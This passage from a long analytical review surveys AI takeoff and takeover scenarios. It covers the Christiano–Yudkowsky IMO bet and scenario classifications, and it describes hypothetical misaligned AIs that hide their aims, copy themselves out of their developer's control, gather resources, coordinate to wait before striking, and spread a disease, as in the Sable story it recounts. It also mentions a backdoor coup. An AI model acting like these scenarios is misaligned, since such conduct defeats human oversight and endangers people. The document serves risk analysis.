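| An AI built before the contest can win gold under its time limits | 8 per cent | At least 16 per cent |
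| An AI built before the contest can solve the hardest problem | 4 per cent | No separate forecast |

Both men thought a gold medal unlikely. They bet no money, and Christiano proposed to keep score in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given to the actual outcome. His own forecast was 8 per cent, and he treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given it twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 per cent and Yudkowsky 84.

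Christiano said that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he thought the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. He said he would change his estimate somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems.

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had entered officially and had the organisers certify its result. OpenAI said that three former medallists had graded its proofs and that its model had worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access. Neither solved problem 6, the hardest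 under Christiano's rule.

*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, was to settle as "yes" if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A comment under the original post reports that it settled as "yes" after Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky therefore won the bet on the gold medal, though Christiano's more confident forecast about the hardest problem was correct.

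It is unclear how much this shows about takeoff. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. The five solved problems rated 25 or less on a scale used by the coach of the American team, and only one other Olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems that easy. The sixth rated 50, which the coach calls "brutal". Publicly available models were already close to solving some of the easier problems. Epoch AI concluded that the main advance was reliability, since each new system had written five complete proofs with a single submission.

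The result also looks less like a jump when compared with 2024, when DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one problem fewer, though with more time. According to figures quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), the median forecast for the first AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. The medal came much sooner than most people had expected in 2021, but forecasts had been moving steadily closer for several years. This is evidence for quick progress, and Yudkowsky deserves some credit for it. It is very weak evidence about whether a self-improving AI would far surpass its predecessors in a day, which neither the contest nor the bet tested.

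### The argument in 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is artificial superintelligence built with anything like present methods. Their central argument is close to the one Yudkowsky had put to Ngo. In their account, companies grow AIs by training and don't understand the systems that result. Training for success produces systems that pursue goals, but not the goals the trainers intended. A superintelligence with such goals would use up what people need to live, and people couldn't stop it.

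The argument needs much less of the fast-unipolar scenario than its conclusion might suggest:

- **Speed.** It doesn't matter whether the AI takes a weekend or ten years to get from human level to superintelligence, so long as people haven't learned to control its goals by then. A slow takeoff helps only if they use the time well.
- **Number of actors.** One builder is enough for the catastrophe, but there could be fifty. Several superintelligences might bargain or fight with one another, and none of them would have a reason to protect people.
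- **Concealment.** The AI's goals have to be hard for people to read or correct. It may also lie about them, which makes matters worse, but a goal that nobody understands is dangerous even if the AI never hides it.
- **Warning.** People may see signs of danger. The argument requires that they fail to stop, or that they carry on in the belief that they have fixed the problem.

The book still relies on a point of no return, when an AI becomes able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a safety method developed before that point has to work on its first real trial after it. A reader who expects many gradual steps can reply that the last system before that point would teach engineers most of what they need to know about the next one. The book repeats the answer from 2021, that a system able to win is in a different position from one that isn't, however similar they are otherwise.

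The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brings back more of the older fast-unipolar scenario. A company trains an AI called Sable, which hides its intentions, copies itself out of the company's control and gathers money and human helpers. It starts an outbreak of a deadly disease and becomes superintelligent only later. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, a single AI with hidden aims defeats humanity, but it does so before any intelligence explosion. Sable can begin with much less than a decisive strategic advantage because people don't know what they are fighting.

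Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere and to enforce the halt. In the pivotal act discussed in 2021, one careful project would instead use a powerful AI to stop all the others. A halt by governments doesn't require a good project to be ahead or an AI that anyone can trust. But governments would have to act on a warning in time, and Yudkowsky had lost hope in them.

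## Pulling the assumptions apart: the scenario classifications of 2020 and 2021

By the time Yudkowsky and Christiano held their 2021 debate, much of it about speed, other writers had begun to list the assumptions inside takeoff scenarios and vary them one at a time. Barnett published his list of definitions on 13 February 2020, after finding that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had supposed.

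Although Hanson thought the world economy might double within months, Barnett filed his scenario under "slow" takeoff, in quotation marks, because Hanson expected no project to pull far ahead of the rest. Tobias Baumann proposed measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems come to produce a large share of economic output, and counting time by economic growth or social change instead of by the calendar. Barnett also used "no takeoff" for the view that growth never becomes very fast, perhaps never passing 30 per cent a year.

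He also raised an objection to his own idea of continuity. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster extrapolating from the eighteenth would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous therefore depends partly on how far back the forecaster looks.

Summarising the list, Shah said the definitions differed mainly in whether one project outpaces the world, how long takeoff lasts in calendar time, and whether output follows its earlier trend. One commenter also wanted to distinguish many AI systems growing side by side from many competing with each other. Fifty systems serving different trades and fifty competing for the same customers are both multipolar, but the commenter thought competition was much more worrying.

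### Four factors and two disasters

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, described two kinds of disaster that resemble the standard scenarios. In one, many AIs gain influence through companies and institutions, but none can take over the world alone. In the other, a single AI gains power through technological breakthroughs, largely outside the wider economy. He discussed four factors that would affect whether people stay in control in either case: how quickly AI develops, how well people can understand the AIs, how tightly people restrict them, and how well governments and companies coordinate.

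Ngo argued that rapid change in the most advanced systems could make concealment easier, because last year's methods for reading them may no longer work. Neuroscientists, by contrast, can study the same kind of brain for decades. He also thought people would find it easier to agree on a response over decades than over weeks, but harder as the number of developers grew. These two effects work against each other in the slow-multipolar scenario, which has both more time and more developers.

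Ngo still connected speed with a single winner. He thought some future technology would very likely give a decisive advantage to an actor who alone possessed it. Whether one AI could take over then depends mainly on whether development is fast enough to concentrate power in that way. This argument depends on the technology spreading during a slower takeoff, which a project could prevent by keeping its methods secret.

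Ngo also complicated the idea of "a single AI." Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack enough hardware to run thousands of copies of itself. He preferred to call these copies a second species. A reader questioned whether humans would form a single side either, asking where the "us" in "us versus the AIs" came from. They expected people to recruit AIs against other people, and to remove restrictions so that their own AIs would win.

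### When many AIs resemble one another

Hubinger took up the copies in December 2020. He thought writers had paid too much attention to speed and too little to how similar the AIs would be. *Homogeneity*, a poll question on LessWrong, later treated this as a variable of its own and asked whether people would create transformative AI systems "all in the same way". Hubinger expected that they mostly would:

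1. Whoever trains the first advanced AI will be able to run many copies of it cheaply.
2. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that AI than to train their own.
3. A state that doesn't trust a foreign system may train a rival, but a failed training run is expensive, so it will copy the method that worked.
4. Developers will use the first AI to help build the next, which will probably end up with similarly good or bad aims.
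5. Reckless developers will eventually be able to build an equivalent system, but by then the leading systems will be far ahead of theirs.

None of these steps requires a fast takeoff or a single owner. Hubinger thought it quite plausible that progress would be slow and continuous, with many organisations using AIs that were all aligned or all misaligned to about the same degree. The first system's aims would then matter almost as much as in a fast takeoff.

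If the AIs are misaligned, their similarity could let them act together. An AI about to be replaced by one with a different goal has a reason to gamble on an early attack. But if the replacement will share its goal, the AI loses little by letting itself be switched off, and all the copies can wait until they can strike together. Hubinger therefore expected no warning shot from such systems.

A commenter pointed out that similar AIs are less likely to cooperate if each one's goal refers to itself. Two copies of an AI that each want to own the red blocks are rivals, though they could work together if both just wanted the world to contain more red blocks. The commenter added that people are also built alike and still fail to coordinate, and asked how the systems would be alike when firms were already adapting GPT-3 to different tasks with different data. Hubinger replied that adapting a sufficiently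 general system mostly specifies which task it should do, without changing its underlying aims.

They also disagreed about warning shots. The commenter listed other ways people might learn of the danger, such as a clumsy AI getting caught or a researcher demonstrating that a system is misaligned. Hubinger thought engineers would find a clumsily deceptive AI during training and not release it. The commenter would count that discovery as a warning shot, so their forecasts were closer than they looked. However, an incident inside a laboratory will probably frighten fewer people than one outside it.

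How much risk additional developers add depends on how similar their systems are. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* argues that as more actors become able to build dangerous systems, it becomes more likely that at least one of them will be careless, unless the systems' safety is correlated. Suppose twenty developers each have a 30 per cent chance of building a misaligned AI. If the chances are independent, about six of the AIs will be misaligned on average, and the chance that none is misaligned is below one in a thousand. If the systems all turn out alike, there is a 70 per cent chance that none is misaligned and a 30 per cent chance that all twenty are. Similarity is therefore much safer if one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, but it may be more dangerous if fourteen aligned systems could have restrained six misaligned ones.

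### Seven scenarios in four boxes

On 8 September 2021, Clarke and Martin published a classification that compared scenarios by three main variables: speed, whether one AI system or many take over, and the systems' kind of misalignment. The first two variables give four combinations.

| | One AI takes over | Many AIs take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Brain in a box | Flash Economy |
| **Slow** | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff with a decisive strategic advantage | Both parts of *What failure looks like*; Christiano's 2021 story; Production Web |

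The seven scenarios cover all four combinations of speed and number of winners. Flash Economy is fast and has several winners because the technology's makers give it away, while Kokotajlo's scenario is slow and has one winner because a leader outspends its rivals. People can therefore describe each combination in some detail, but this doesn't show that all four are equally likely. Four of the seven scenarios are slow and multipolar, and those four came from two authors, Christiano and Critch.

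Clarke and Martin used "fast" to mean a sudden jump, over a very short period, far beyond what past progress would suggest. Their definition combines duration with continuity, so Kokotajlo's scenario counts as slow even if a century of progress happens in a year, as long as there is no sudden jump.

Their third variable is whether the bad aims come from what training rewards (an outer failure) or from another goal the AI picks up (an inner failure). Flash Economy, Production Web, the first part of *What failure looks like* and Christiano's 2021 story are outer failures, and the second part of *What failure looks like* is an inner failure. The brain in a box and Kokotajlo's leader could be either.

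Whether a failure is inner or outer doesn't determine whether the AI hides its aims. Christiano's influence-seeking systems have an inner failure and hide it, and the systems in his 2021 story have an outer failure and also deceive people. An AI with an inner failure might also show it openly, like a robot that keeps picking up red blocks in front of engineers who wanted green ones. Clarke and Martin discussed concealment only within the individual stories, so a reader of the summary can't tell which scenarios depend on it.

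They did use the third variable to think about warnings. They compared the things that training rewards to a window through which the AI sees the world. When the window covers much of what people care about, as in the first part of *What failure looks like*, the AI is penalised for most accidents and so avoids them. In Production Web the window shows little besides output, so more accidents go unpunished and people get more warnings. Competition then has to be stronger to explain why people carry on despite the warnings. This link between misalignment and warnings doesn't involve speed, but it assumes that firms deploy the AIs before the AIs can foresee that an accident would get them shut down.

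In a follow-up, Martin, with Clarke's help, argued that competitive pressure plays the same role in slow scenarios as speed does in fast ones. Fast scenarios usually need a more capable AI, because it has to seize power from a weak position, without having been given factories and money beforehand.

He also considered how well engineers can correct AIs by fixing one problem at a time. If such fixes always work, there is no catastrophe. If they never work, failures pile up and may frighten people into stopping. He thought the greatest danger was that fixes would work on weak systems, people would trust the systems with more and more, and then the fixes would stop working.

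Varying these characteristics produced new scenarios. In one, takeoff is slow and a single AI wins despite being barely more capable than its rivals, because nobody can counter its one exceptional skill, such as manipulation. In another, AIs loyal to their own countries misjudge one another and fight a war that their operators can't stop.

### What the researchers thought likely

Clarke and Martin cited *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), which Clarke had run with Carlier and Schuett. The three contacted 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 responded. Most of the respondents worked at organisations concerned with AI safety or governance, such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

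| Scenario | Mean share |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 16 per cent |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 (the whimper) | 18 per cent |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 (the bang) | 16 per cent |
| War and misuse of AI, together | 26 per cent |
| Other | 25 per cent |

These percentages are conditional on an AI catastrophe occurring, so they don't show how likely one is. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent could both answer 16 per cent for "Superintelligence". The first would then put the overall chance of a "Superintelligence" catastrophe at 0.8 per cent, and the second at 8 per cent.

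The averages also hide wide disagreement. For every scenario, at least one person gave an estimate of 70 per cent or more. Half of the estimates for "Superintelligence" lay between 5 and 20 per cent. The median respondent's confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). Sixty-nine per cent had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since they entered the field. Carlier and his colleagues warned that these people did not necessarily find a fast takeoff less plausible than before, as they might have come to think that something else would happen first.

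The 2020 survey is also limited by its sample. It went mainly to people who had already chosen to work on AI risk, so it is better evidence of which dangers those people worried about than of which dangers are real. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that two earlier and broader surveys of AI experts could have suffered from response bias, because people who found the subject silly might not have replied.

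The options kept some of the old pairings. "Superintelligence" meant a single hostile AI that *quickly* becomes capable of complete world domination, while the two options taken from Christiano described AIs in the plural and gave no speed. A respondent who expected one AI to win slowly had to choose "other" or an option that didn't quite fit, so the figures can't show how likely the researchers thought a fast takeoff or a single winner was. Carlier and his colleagues acknowledged several limits of the design and thought it was probably a mistake to name the first option after Bostrom's book, which describes many scenarios.

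### Assuming nothing about takeoff

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* has no premise about takeoff. He thought the case for worrying about AI needed only that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and that bad objectives might give them reasons to disempower people.

Much of Carlsmith's report is about why somebody would deploy such agents. He imagined genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than people, that would design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment, but would take power if that got them more. Scientists keep them in a laboratory at first. When a pandemic starts, somebody will want to use them, and anyone who refuses may lose to a rival who uses them. Even if each person takes only a small risk, the risks add up. But he doubted that competition always has this effect. Drug companies also race to be first,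 but this hasn't caused a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and customers prevent it.

Clarke and Martin at first linked this analysis only to the second part of *What failure looks like*. Shah commented that it was meant to cover all the scenarios. One of the two authors partly agreed but made an exception for the brain in a box, where an AI becomes so capable so quickly that nobody makes a considered decision to deploy it. Shah replied that making no assumption about takeoff speed is different from assuming that takeoff won't be fast. A proof about triangles with no assumption about right angles also applies to right-angled triangles.

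Carlsmith confirmed this reading. He meant the report to apply to fast and slow takeoffs, to one AI or many, and to inner and outer failures. He had discussed deployment and warning shots partly to answer people who think that everything will be fine without a brain in a box. The exception still has some force, because if an AI escapes almost immediately, the discussion of deployment and warning shots is unnecessary. His basic argument remains, but it then needs a different account of how the AI gets its power.

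### Three doctrines in 2026

A more recent classification sorts experts' views instead of scenarios. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues for a 2026 conference, divides published statements into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine is that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine is that people will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over much human work without ending humanity or the system of separate states.

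The dominance doctrine holds that fast AI progress will produce a single winner. Its supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. But as Kokotajlo's comparison with accelerating cars showed, a gap in capability can grow without the lead in time getting longer. The doctrine therefore still depends on rivals being unable to copy the leader, or on the leader striking before they copy it.

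Unlike the older scenario, this one does not involve an AI with hidden aims, because the winner is a state or company that controls its AI. But people can still hide theirs. Amadori and colleagues describe a possible "snap coup", in which an engineer, for example, secretly builds a backdoor into the system and turns it against the government that owns it.

The extinction doctrine covers both of the standard catastrophes, a sudden takeover by a single AI that had been cooperating and a gradual transfer of control to AIs throughout the economy. It therefore leaves out differences over the number of AIs and over concealment. Besides the ending, its supporters share mainly the expectation that superintelligence may well arrive soon and that AI will speed up its own development.

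Slower progress appears mainly in the replacement doctrine, where there is no catastrophe. Amadori and his colleagues allow for exceptions, and place essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in this group, although both expect very fast progress. They also say that many experts hedge between doctrines. But someone could expect AI to take fifty years to pass human ability, and expect people to then lose control of it for good. That person would agree with the replacement doctrine about pace and the extinction doctrine about the outcome.
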